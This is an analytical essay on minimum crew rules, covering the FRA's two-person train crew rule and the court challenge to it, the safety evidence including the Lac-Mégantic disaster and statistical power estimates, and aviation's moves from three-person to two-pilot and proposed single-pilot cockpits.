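Judge Elizabeth Branch would have struck the rule down for two reasons, one of which was that the FRA had reversed itself without an adequate explanation. When an agency's new policy depends on findings that contradict its old ones, it has to explain why it now sees the facts differently. In 2019 the FRA said that six research reports did not show one-person crews to be less safe. In 2024 it relied on the same reports and said that it had previously given the safety concerns in them too little weight.

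The majority answered that there was no earlier policy to reverse, because the Ninth Circuit had vacated the 2019 order. Branch thought the Ninth Circuit's ruling canceled the order's legal force but not the agency's findings, and she pointed out that the FRA itself had said it was changing its position. She seems right that the FRA changed its position in the ordinary sense, whatever the legal effect of a vacated order.

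The majority also answered that the FRA had in any case explained itself, by reassessing the research after losing in court and by citing new trends. Branch found that the evidence on longer trains came from a study published in May 2019 using data from 2008 to 2017, and that the evidence on new technology came from a 2009 report the agency had already considered. The rise in human-error accidents did include later years, but the FRA had not linked it to crew size. Her findings weaken the claim that circumstances had changed, but they do not rule out that the agency was too dismissive of the research in 2019, which the majority thought was a sufficient reason by itself.

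Branch also objected to the $6.6 million cost estimate, which covered alerters, paperwork and administration but not the second person's wages. The FRA reasoned that railroads with two-person crews would carry on as before, and those that wanted one-person crews could apply for approval. At the oral argument, however, its lawyer acknowledged that the agency expected most railroads to operate with two people. The railroads went further, calling the approval standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice".

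The majority called that speculation. It also found that the railroads had no usable estimate of the wages at stake, because their figures came from the 2016 proposal, which would have banned one-person crews outright on some hazardous trains. The FRA's 2016 analysis estimated the net cost of second crew members at $2.01 million over ten years, or around $290,000 a year on the agency's discounting. That would cover the pay of only a few employees, so the agency must have assumed that very few trains would otherwise have switched to one-person crews.

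Branch has the stronger economic argument. The rule keeps many conductors on trains only if approval is hard to get, and in that case their wages are its main cost. The FRA relied on the safety benefit of a second person but treated the wages as avoidable. This did not settle the legal question, because the law does not require the FRA to weigh costs and the judges disagreed about how much a flaw in a voluntary estimate should count.

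### After the ruling

The rule remains in force. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* criticized the decision, noting that Democratic presidents had appointed the two judges in the majority and President Trump had appointed the dissenter. The railroads could ask the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case or the Supreme Court to review it.

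How the FRA handles petitions from large railroads will be better evidence about the rule than anything in the opinion. The agency estimated that the railroads' petitions and risk assessments would cost about $561,000 over ten years, which is very little compared with what a large railroad could save on conductors. Large railroads therefore have a strong reason to apply if they have a realistic chance of approval. Each petition and decision goes into a public docket.

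A later administration could try to repeal the rule if it followed the same procedure and explained its reasons. A statute would be harder to undo, and the unions have been seeking one. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that on 21 May a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which includes a two-person crew mandate, to a five-year transportation bill. The rail industry had fought the measure. Trump backed it while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, and the engineers' union, BLET, quoted a post in which he urged Republicans to vote yes. In 2019, by contrast, his first administration had tried to stop even the states from requiring two people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) then approved the whole bill 62 to 2.

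The bill has made little progress since. By late June it had stalled before reaching a vote in the full House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026), which called the rail safety amendment controversial. In July Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for highways, was leaning against attaching the amendment to any short-term extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). In early September Congress passed a stopgap that funds the government through 11 December, which Kimble (2026) said would delay the five-year bill until at least winter. The House committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said he still intended to pass it.

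## Whether two people in the cab are safer than one

Neither the FRA nor the railroads had accident rates that could settle whether a second crew member makes a train safer. The available evidence comes from accident investigations, studies of the conductor's work, research that the railroads submitted, and railways that already run trains with one person. Most of it suggests that removing the conductor and changing nothing else makes a railroad less safe, but that a railroad can operate safely with one-person crews if it finds other ways to do the conductor's work.

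### What the accident reports can show

In 2019, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) reviewed accident reports from 2002 to 2018 and found that its records did not show one-person crews to be less safe. According to its *Train Crew Staffing* (2019), the agency could not say that a larger crew would have prevented any of the accidents involving one-person crews. But the FRA did not collect the mileage of one-person or two-person trains, so it could not calculate and compare their accident rates.

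Reading the reports one by one did not solve this problem, because they did not identify accidents that the lack of a second person had contributed to. If a lone engineer runs past a stop signal, we cannot tell from the report whether a conductor would have called out the signal in time.

Another gap in the accident form, according to the Eleventh Circuit, was that it recorded how many crew members were on the train but not how many were in the controlling cab. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed this out in 2016 after investigating the derailment of an Amtrak train in Philadelphia. It wanted the FRA to collect that number and use it to evaluate crew-size rules. The FRA referred the idea to its advisory committee in 2018, and the committee was still working on it a year later.

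A passenger train's engineer normally sits alone in the cab while the conductor rides with the passengers. The Federal Railroad Administration does not count this as a one-person crew, so crew size doesn't show how many people are in the cab. Passenger trains provide a good deal of experience with a single lookout, though in conditions unlike those of a long freight train.

The railroads and the unions drew opposite conclusions from the missing data. The Association of American Railroads' *Crew Size* quotes the safety board's statement that there was too little data to show that a second qualified person in the cab prevents accidents. The board also said it had investigated many accidents in which both members of a two-person crew made mistakes. *FRA just reduced the prospects of a safer railroad industry*, from SMART, the parent union of SMART-TD, blamed the FRA for failing to collect the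 data and called the agency's reasoning "mystifying in its logic". The union had a point, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit also faulted the agency over the missing data.

### What the FRA used instead in 2024

The FRA still had no accident rate for one-person trains in 2024, so it cited rates for all trains. Accidents caused by human error rose from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022, and their share of all train accidents rose from 38.5 to 45.6 percent. Poor train handling or badly assembled trains caused 28 main-track accidents in 2013 and between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022.

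The large railroads had at least two people on every main-line train during these years, so most of the increase probably happened on trains with two-person crews. The increase is therefore not evidence that a second person prevents mistakes, but it gives some support to the agency's narrower point that railroads should be cautious about cutting crews while trains are getting longer and mistakes are becoming more frequent.

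The Federal Railroad Administration's most concrete argument for a second person was that an engineer might collapse with nobody else on board. It wanted to prevent this "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred". That is reasonable, since a train without a conscious driver is clearly dangerous. But an alerter also stops the train if the engineer stops responding, and the rule requires one on most one-person freight trains. The argument is therefore a better reason to require alerters than to require a second person.

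Parking a train is harder to automate. Air brakes leak, so federal rules require railroads to check that the hand brakes will hold an unattended train with its air brakes released. The FRA said that a person working alone could not do this without breaking other operating requirements, presumably because the engineer has to leave the cab to set hand brakes along the cars, with nobody at the controls while the air brakes hold the train.

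### How many miles a comparison would need

Suppose that one-person trains really have 25 percent more accidents per mile than two-person trains, and that a researcher can compare two groups that have run equal distances. Accidents are rare, so chance has a large effect on the number in each group. For an 80 percent probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the safer group needs to have had about this many accidents:

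7.84 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the ratio of the two accident rates and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the uncertainty in ln r, whose variance is roughly one divided by the number of accidents in the first group plus one divided by the number in the second. The 7.84 is the square of 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5 percent level and 0.84 for the 80 percent probability.

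When r is 1.25, the formula gives about 283 accidents. The FRA's figures for 2022 imply about 2.9 train accidents of all kinds per million train-miles, since human error caused 1.34 per million, or 45.6 percent of the total. At that rate, the two-person trains would have to run about 96 million miles to have 283 accidents, and the one-person trains would have to run just as far.

| Extra accidents per mile with one person | Accidents needed in the two-person group | Train-miles needed in each group, counting all accidents | Train-miles needed in each group, counting only human error |
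|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 560 million | 1,230 million |
| 25% | 283 | 96 million | 211 million |
| 50% | 79 | 27 million | 59 million |
| 100% | 24 | 8 million | 18 million |

The last column may describe the better study, even though it looks worse. A second person can do little about a broken rail. If losing that person raises human-error accidents by 25 percent and leaves other accidents unchanged, total accidents rise by only about 11 percent. A study of all accidents would then need more than 400 million miles in each group instead of 211 million.

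Nobody can compare these figures with the mileage of one-person trains, because the FRA has not collected it. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, which operated the train that destroyed the center of Lac-Mégantic, ran two freight trains a day on its line of about 125 miles between that town and Farnham, Quebec, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. If both trains had always had one-person crews, they would have covered about 91,000 miles a year and needed more than a thousand years to reach 96 million. At the American rate, they would have had an accident about every 3.7 years. At a rate 25 percent higher, they would have had one about every three years, a difference no manager could have noticed.

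The one-person and two-person groups do not have to be the same size, because two-person trains run so many miles that chance has little effect on their accident rate. If a researcher knew that rate exactly, about 157 accidents on one-person trains would be enough for the comparison, which would take about 43 million miles. Many railroads together could reach that total if they reported their mileage. The 2024 rule requires annual reports from railroads that get special approval, but not from the existing one-person operations on short lines.

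The comparison would be unfair even with more mileage, because existing one-person freight operations are mostly on smaller railroads, whose operations the FRA considers generally less complex than those of the big carriers. The two groups' accident rates would probably differ regardless of crew size, just as one-man yard engines differed from larger engines in the 1940s.

### The railroads' studies and the crews' testimony

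The Association of American Railroads submitted three studies when the FRA first considered a rule. It paid the consulting firm Oliver Wyman for two of them. One concluded that one-person crews in North America appeared at least as safe as larger crews, and the other concluded that European railways were similar enough to American ones to serve as a model. The third study, by the consulting firm ICF, estimated almost no difference in accident rates between one-person and two-person crews on main lines with fully working positive train control, the automatic braking system.

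The railroads stood to save a lot of money if regulators accepted these conclusions. The studies could still be right, but each has a weak point. The North American comparison had no federal mileage to use, so any accident rates in it must depend on estimates or figures from individual railroads. It also had to account for the differences between railroads that use one-person crews and those that do not. A risk model like ICF's doesn't need that mileage, because it estimates how often each kind of accident happens and how crew size changes that. But it depends on an assumption about how often a second person catches a mistake, which is the main point in dispute.

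Supporters of a rule relied mostly on testimony. About 1,400 of the nearly 1,600 comments on the 2016 proposal came from individuals, most of whom identified themselves as current or former crew members. They also had an interest in the rule, since it would protect their jobs. The unions and other supporters argued that the work was too demanding for one person, that new technology would make it more complicated, and that fatigue from irregular schedules was more dangerous for someone working alone.

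### What researchers found in the conductor's work

Before 2013 the Federal Railroad Administration sponsored a different kind of research, on fatigue and on the work of engineers, freight conductors and passenger conductors. Some of it used cognitive task analysis, in which researchers work out what people doing a job have to notice, remember and decide, usually by interviewing and watching them.

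These studies found that the engineer and conductor watch the line, plan ahead, and solve problems together. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which summarized the findings, added that steep mountain lines make the conductor's job considerably more complex. The researchers expected that positive train control would not replace all the mental support a conductor gives an engineer.

The panels that studied the fireman in the 1940s and 1950s mostly asked whether somebody else could take over each of his tasks. The task studies found work that is harder to reassign, because some of it consists of the engineer and conductor checking each other, which an engineer cannot do alone. A dispatcher can do part of the conductor's checking by radio, and the Canadian board thought confirming critical actions this way would keep some of the benefit, but a dispatcher cannot see the track or the gauges.

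Some railroads argue that an engineer is more attentive alone, with no one to rely on and no conversation to distract him. This may be true of some engineers on some trips. The Canadian board accepted that working alone could have such benefits, but it also listed risks, including uncorrected errors, a tendency to take shortcuts, fatigue, and physical tasks that take one person longer.

This research shows that the conductor's work is useful and identifies what a railroad would have to replace if it removed the conductor, but none of it measured how many accidents a conductor prevents. The FRA could therefore read the same studies differently in 2019 and 2024.

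A 2012 study by Canada's National Research Council for Transport Canada, the federal transport department, concluded that cutting a crew to one person reduces safety unless a railway also changes its operations and adds suitable technology. The council recommended a two-year trial on one or two routes with detailed monitoring, but the recommendation was not binding. Transport Canada had commissioned the study because the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway wanted to run one-person trains. The study was due in October 2009 and arrived in March 2012. That July, the railway began running one-person trains between Farnham and Lac-Mégantic.

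### What happened at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked an oil train on the main track at Nantes, about seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. The train had 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil. The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives, a special caboose and one freight car. He then tested them without releasing the locomotives' air brakes, although a proper test requires releasing all the air brakes first. The test therefore showed only that the hand brakes and the locomotives' air brakes together could hold the train. He left the lead locomotive running, which kept up the air pressure.

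That locomotive had run badly all day and was now producing thick smoke. The engineer and a dispatcher agreed to deal with it in the morning. The taxi driver taking the engineer to his hotel saw oil droplets landing on the windshield and asked him whether he should leave the locomotive like that. The engineer left it, and it caught fire shortly before midnight. Firefighters shut off its fuel, which put out the fire and stopped the engine. The railway sent a track foreman with no locomotive experience, and nobody started another engine. Air leaked from the brakes for about an hour until the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the middle of town, where the oil it was carrying caught fire and killed 47 people.

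The train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place. The hand brakes supplied about 48,600, and the locomotives' air brakes supplied another 215,500 until their air pressure fell. The railway's chart required at least nine hand brakes, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found in its tests that nine would not have held the train. Without air brakes, the engineer would have needed to set between 18 and 26 hand brakes.

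### What the Canadian board concluded about crew size

The board considered whether a second crew member would have changed how the engineer secured the train or the decision to leave the smoking locomotive running.

On the first, the board's tests showed that one person could have set enough hand brakes in a reasonable time. A survey of the railway's practice found that lone engineers sometimes set fewer than the minimum and that two-person crews met it more consistently. But the board could not say how many more brakes this engineer would have set with a conductor beside him, and the minimum would not have been enough anyway. Because he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, he would probably not have realized that he needed more, even with a second person there. Some of the railway's other engineers also left the air brakes on when they secured trains.

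On the second, the engineer had asked a dispatcher for an opinion but had said the smoke would settle down. Neither mentioned the company procedure for shutting down a locomotive with abnormal smoke. The board noted that only the taxi driver questioned the decision, and that his remarks did not carry the weight of a qualified employee's. The board could not tell whether a conductor would have persuaded the engineer to act differently.

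Overall, the board wrote that "it could not be concluded whether" one-person operation had contributed to either failure. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration summarized this as finding no direct causal connection. That is literally true, but it sounds more reassuring than the board's finding, which left the question undecided.

The survey is probably the report's most useful evidence on crew size because it compared one-person and two-person crews doing the same task on the same railway. Crews also park trains far more often than they have accidents, so a study of parked trains can find differences that accident counts would miss. Two-person crews set the minimum number of brakes more often, but this does not show that they had fewer accidents. A second person also helps less when both have learned the same wrong method, as they might have on a railway where the bad test was common.

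The board was much more definite about how the railway had prepared for one-person crews. The company had planned about four hours of training, but several engineers, including this one, got only a short briefing in a manager's office, some of them less than an hour before their first trip alone. The briefings did not cover tasks conductors normally did, such as working out how many hand brakes to set. The company's risk assessment listed 16 risks, but not that of securing a train alone. Transport Canada's regional staff had doubts about the railway, but since a change in the operating rules in 2008 the railway had not needed the department's approval.

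Crew size was also only one of many possible factors. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors. The train was parked on a sloping stretch of the main line, next to a siding that had a derail, a device that forces a runaway off the rails before it can reach the main line. The board recommended additional physical defenses of this kind because more than 120 runaways had affected main lines in Canada since 1996. A derail would still have been in place during the fire, when a conductor would most likely have been off duty along with the engineer.

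### Railways that run with one person

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada made its clearest finding against one-person operation after a collision on another Canadian railway, the Quebec, North Shore and Labrador. The collision happened in 1996, on the second day of one-person crews. The board found that one-person operation had contributed because the railway had neither analyzed the change thoroughly nor put effective compensating measures in place. This is hard to reconcile with the FRA's statement, in 2016 and again in 2019, that it had no information suggesting that a second person could have prevented any earlier accident with a one-person crew.

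The railway went back to one-person crews in 1997 under 69 new conditions, after a working group of managers, employees and officials agreed on minimum operating conditions. Engineers and dispatchers got 120 to 130 hours of training, and supervisors watched engineers more closely. The railway fitted its lead locomotives and the maintenance vehicles on its main track with devices that detect other equipment nearby. Transport Canada recommended this approach to the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic as a model in 2003, but the company thought it could not meet the conditions and dropped the idea of one-person crews for several years. It later adopted them without those conditions.

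Railways in Europe, Australia and New Zealand also run trains with one person. In many countries they have used technology to make up for the missing crew member. Some regulators consider whether a company can carry out its plan before they allow it. Others accredit the operator, limit permission to a particular territory and type of train, and require approval for every change. The Canadian board concluded from this experience that one-person operation can be safe when railways identify the risks and reliably control them.

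Foreign experience shows that one-person operation can work, but it is little evidence of what American railroads would lose by removing the conductor from trains they already run. Some American freight trains are now nearly three miles long. In the 1950s, European trains were lighter and stations closer together, and where that is still true, help can reach a lone driver sooner. Railways abroad also had years to adapt their equipment and rules to one-person crews, and a railroad that copied only the crew size would lack those adaptations.

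### What positive train control replaces

A second person who reads signals aloud can keep an engineer from passing a stop signal or taking a curve too fast. Positive train control does much the same by braking the train. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, it is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. On lines where it works, it takes over much of the checking that once justified a second lookout, without the risk that a crew member gets bored or assumes the other person has seen the signal.

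The FRA identified eight safety functions of the conductor that positive train control does not perform. The four hazards the system addresses do not include runaways of parked trains, like the one that rolled away from Nantes with its engines off. It also would not have helped in a case that a former engineer described to the FRA, in which a conductor saved a child on the track.

The failures that worried the FRA included planned and unplanned outages, startup faults, and malfunctions on the road. If a second person mainly serves as a backup during these failures, that person's value depends on how often they occur, which railroads can measure far more easily than the effect of crew size on accidents. More reliable equipment weakens this argument for a conductor, but not the argument for having someone to set hand brakes or inspect the cars.

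### Casselton and the work after an accident

In December 2013 an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three, and they did not prevent the collision. The FRA focused more on what they did afterward. In 2016 it praised "heroic actions" by crew members that kept the oil fire from getting out of control, and it thought the oil train's crew members had potentially saved each other's lives. It concluded at the time that one person could not have helped as much.

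In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration reviewed the same events and concluded that the railroad, BNSF, could have achieved what the grain train's crew did by sending other employees to the scene. After the accident, BNSF listed the emergency resources along its oil routes and chose places to store equipment. Sending other employees is a reasonable way to move undamaged cars away from a fire, if the employees arrive in time. It would do much less for an injured engineer in a wrecked locomotive, who needs help within minutes.

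Accident rates do not measure the benefits of a second person after an accident, because an accident counts the same however well the crew deals with it. Much of the testimony in favor of two people concerns these benefits, so the dispute over accident statistics does not affect it. Mike Rankin, a conductor, told the FRA that after a collision at a crossing he had separated a train blocking it so that an ambulance could reach an injured teenager. He thought this had probably saved the teenager's life. A firefighters' union worried that a lone crew member would be less likely to tell them what the train was carrying or to separate its cars.

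The time it takes to clear a crossing is easy to estimate, unlike the number of accidents that a conductor prevents. A representative of Louisiana's towns told the FRA about trains as long as 11,000 feet, or 2.1 miles. If a train that long stops with its middle on a crossing, a conductor walking back from the locomotive at three miles per hour would arrive in about 20 minutes, uncouple the cars and radio the engineer to pull forward. A lone engineer would need more than 40 minutes, because he would have to secure the train, walk to the crossing, uncouple the cars and walk back before pulling forward. An employee driving a truck from 20 miles away at 40 miles per hour would arrive in about half an hour.

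The conductor on board is the fastest of the three here, but the order can change. On a three-mile train, a crossing near the rear is almost an hour's walk from the locomotive, so the truck would get there first. If the nearest truck is 60 miles away, the conductor would be faster. A railroad that wants to run such a train with one person could time all three in drills on the actual route, in daylight and at night.

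## The flight engineer and the second pilot

Airlines report how many flights each type of aircraft makes, a kind of figure that American railroads lack, so researchers can compare accidents per departure for aircraft with two and three people in the cockpit. The third person was the flight engineer, who looked after the engines and other systems while two pilots flew.

### The 80,000-pound rule

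*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traced the flight engineer's position to Pan American Airways, which in 1933 began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. On later piston-engined airliners the engineer also controlled engine power and monitored fuel consumption. On the early jets he sat at a panel behind the pilots and managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and cabin-pressure systems.

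After several accidents to four-engined airliners, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the airlines' safety rules, held hearings on crew size in October 1947. Pilots and engineers argued that heavier traffic, constant radio work and more complex aircraft made a third crew member necessary. The airlines answered that domestic flights no longer required any of the engineer's old duties. In 1948 the board required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

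Weight was a better guide here than for locomotives, since heavier aircraft tended to have more engines and systems, but it still did not measure the crew's work. The rule required a third crew member on the first American jet airliners, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, but the versions for the military and foreign airlines flew without one.

In April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight test for new designs. From then on, manufacturers had to show that their proposed crew could operate the aircraft safely, given each person's workload, how easily they could reach the controls and the kinds of flying involved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight engineer* (1965) keeps the old test for aircraft types certificated before 2 January 1964, so an airline that flew a 707 today would still need an engineer.

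The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967, but labor contracts kept a third person on some 737s. In 1970 arbitrators required a third pilot on United Air Lines' 737s for the length of the next contract. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two, because Aloha had light traffic and fair weather. By 1979 only United and Western still carried three.

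### The task force and its 230 accidents

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new and more automated version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan gave a three-member task force 120 days to review the decision. John McLucas, the chairman, ran a division of the satellite company Comsat. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research center, and Howard Leaf was inspector general of the Air Force. None of them represented an airline or a union, although McLucas had once led the FAA. By contrast, four of the seven members of Arbitration Board 282 had represented the railroads or their workers.

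The task force's staff counted 230 accidents to scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. The task force called 74 of them crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
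| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the first row is misleading, because turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 account for most of it. The last row favors three people, but the rates imply that the average flight lasted about 55 minutes with two people and an hour and 50 minutes with three. Crew-related accidents happened mostly during takeoff and landing, so an aircraft on short flights faces more danger per hour. The two groups had similar rates per departure, which is the fairer comparison.

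The table doesn't give the number of crew-related accidents for each crew size, but its rates fit only if about 23 happened to two-person crews and 51 to three-person crews. With so few accidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the two-person rate per departure runs from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40 percent above it. The third person could therefore have brought a substantial benefit or a substantial harm without this being clear from the record.

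McLucas and colleagues found the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that aircraft flown by two people were at least as safe. That conclusion does not follow from the finding. Their evidence did rule out a very large loss of safety, which the American figures on one-person trains cannot do.

The 737 allowed a better comparison because airlines flew it with both two-person and three-person crews. The task force found no significant difference there either, but it did not publish the separate accident rates. The 737 evidence was also limited, with only five rule violations counted for two-person crews and three for three-person crews.

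### The pilots' objections

ALPA argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety by taking over work when the pilots were busiest, watching for other aircraft and helping if a pilot collapsed. It did not claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe, and it accepted that better technology and air traffic control might one day make the third person unnecessary.

Some evidence supported the union. In confidential reports that crews sent to NASA, two-person crews appeared to report more departures from their assigned altitude. In near-collisions reported by three-person crews who had time to react, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases, about what one would expect if all three watched equally, even though the engineer had the worst view. But crews chose whether to file these reports, and the pilots might have seen many of the same aircraft a moment later.

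The task force gave more weight to a National Transportation Safety Board study of approach and landing accidents. The third crew member had warned the pilot about straying from the flight path in only 2 of the 12 accidents involving three-person crews. This is weak evidence against the engineer, because the study left out flights on which a warning had prevented an accident.

ALPA also criticized the tests of the DC-9-80. Douglas, the manufacturer, had measured how much of the available time the crew's physical tasks took, which left out mental effort. Douglas then flew the aircraft on airline-style schedules with its own pilots and the FAA's, simulating equipment failures and a pilot's collapse. ALPA pointed out that the flight logs recorded numerous errors even though the workload never became high. It wanted ordinary airline pilots to fly demanding scenarios in a simulator, in crews of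 two and crews of three.

McLucas and colleagues conceded that the method did not measure mental workload but found no better accepted one. They rejected the side-by-side test because differences between pilots, training and cockpits would probably hide the effect of crew size. That is a practical objection, but an effect too small to see in a simulator could still matter over millions of flights. Their argument about distractions was stronger. If calls from the cabin interrupted the pilots during a descent, an airline could stop the calls instead of hiring someone to answer them.

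Their report of 2 July 1981 concluded that a third person on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. They also urged the FAA to involve airline pilots in future tests and to speed up work on collision-avoidance equipment.

### After the flight engineer

Airlines made the change at different times. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* described a domestic airline receiving A310s with three crew seats and another ordering three-person 767s, although Boeing planned a two-pilot version. Later airliners had two-pilot cockpits, and the flight engineer disappeared as airlines retired the older jets.

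Over the following decades, the world's rate of fatal airliner accidents fell several-fold. This shows that airlines can fly very safely with two pilots, but not what a third person would have added. At the same time, engines became more reliable, warning systems began to alert crews to terrain and nearby aircraft, and airlines trained pilots to work better as a team. Removing the engineer could have done some harm that these improvements outweighed.

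Designers had also changed the flight engineer's job before airlines eliminated the position. On the DC-9, they simplified the systems and put every control and indicator within reach or view of both pilots. Machines could take over the engineer's main work, which was managing machinery, whereas much of the second pilot's work is checking another person.

### What the second pilot does

European rules require two pilots on every airliner with jet engines or more than nine passenger seats. One flies while the other monitors, handles the radio and confirms important actions. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations. A later step would be to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

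The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that the aim is to extend the limits on flight time, because a pilot who has rested on board could work a longer day. The economics support that reading. Researchers who assumed the limits would stay the same expected no economic benefit, only new costs for equipment and training. Airlines would save mainly if two pilots could fly routes that now need a relief pilot.

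The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned those researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to find out whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined published research, interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments. The researchers worked through the flight scenario by scenario, from a routine radio call to a fire, much as the Canadian royal commission had worked through the fireman's duties. They found several scenarios in which nobody had an adequate substitute for the second pilot.

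A second pilot can catch slips that a lone pilot would have to notice himself. In one simulator session, a passenger fell ill and the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed it together. This single case shows how the safeguard works but doesn't give an error rate. Software can check predictable entries, such as a mistyped altitude, much more easily than a judgment like the choice of airport.

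In a 1971 experiment, pilots feigned subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. A system that replaced the second pilot would have to do as well. Heart monitors and eye trackers give false alarms or miss cases, and pilots dislike wearing sensors. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average to be found, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

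*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2003 Waterfall train accident in Australia, in which the driver was incapacitated but the dead-man pedal stayed down. American rail unions had feared that dead-man pedals could fail this way.

A resting pilot woken to take over may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds, so the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask almost at once. A colleague in the next seat is already awake and knows what the aircraft is doing.

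Not every task suffered in the study. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. But 80 percent of the crews in that experiment reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period. The concept also assumed that a pilot would be alone for 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average.

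### How often a second pilot has to take over

Pilots rarely collapse suddenly and completely. For pilots aged 55 to 64, Roelen and colleagues estimate between 0.06 and 1.04 cases per million hours. If pilots of that age flew a million 150-minute cruise periods alone, fewer than three would be expected to collapse. In each case the aircraft would fly unsupervised until someone reached the controls.

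In their survey of 6,300 European pilots, respondents recalled taking control from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in every 20 years of flying. They flew roughly 500 hours a year on average, so that is 100 takeovers per million hours, over 200 times the 0.45 medical incapacitations per million hours in an earlier study. The definitions differ, since many pilots counted a colleague who had fallen asleep. Pilots with something to report were probably also more likely to finish the questionnaire, and a few extreme answers raised the average. The survey is better evidence of what disables pilots than of how often it happens. Respondents mentioned fatigue most, ahead of stomach illness.

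Two-pilot flying also leaves one pilot alone at the controls at times. European guidance lets the other pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, and pilots leave the cockpit to use the toilet. The proposal would extend this existing risk to about three times the length of the nap and move the sleeping pilot out of the cockpit.

### The single-pilot proposal in 2026

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety for single-pilot cruise "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not shown them all the planned equipment, so this does not establish that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. The proposer has to show that the smaller crew is as safe, as large American railroads must when they want one-person crews.

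EASA accepted the result and said it matched expectations, but Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, saw a change of heart at the agency. FLYER reported the European Cockpit Association's view that the idea had stalled for the time being. The two-pilot requirement remains in force in 2026. EASA plans to develop a "smart cockpit", with aids that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness, and to try it with two pilots on board. It will consider smaller crews only if that experience shows a safety benefit.

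NASA, working with the FAA, compared three crew arrangements to measure what human pilots contribute, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. NASA wanted to identify automation that could help two-pilot crews and eventually permit smaller ones. The pilots' union ALPA cites studies in which two-pilot crews kept to the flight path better than smaller crews, though the union has an obvious interest in that result.

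### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 the first officer of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out, and the strengthened door prevented the captain from getting back in. Three days later EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. Many followed the recommendation by sending in a flight attendant whenever a pilot left, as American airlines already did.

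The attendant could not fly the aircraft. The attendant's one plainly useful duty was to open the door if the remaining pilot refused, and perhaps to discourage him from refusing. This duty addressed a gap in the two-pilot system, which relies on the other pilot being present. Medical examinations do not close the gap, because pilots who fear for their licenses hide mental illness. Roelen and colleagues estimate that examiners miss at least half of such problems.

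The practice was meant to guard against an extremely rare crime, but it introduced risks on every toilet break. Each exchange of places kept the secure door open longer, and passengers could easily observe the routine. The practice also gave more people access to the controls and took an attendant away from the cabin. A determined pilot might have overpowered the attendant anyway.

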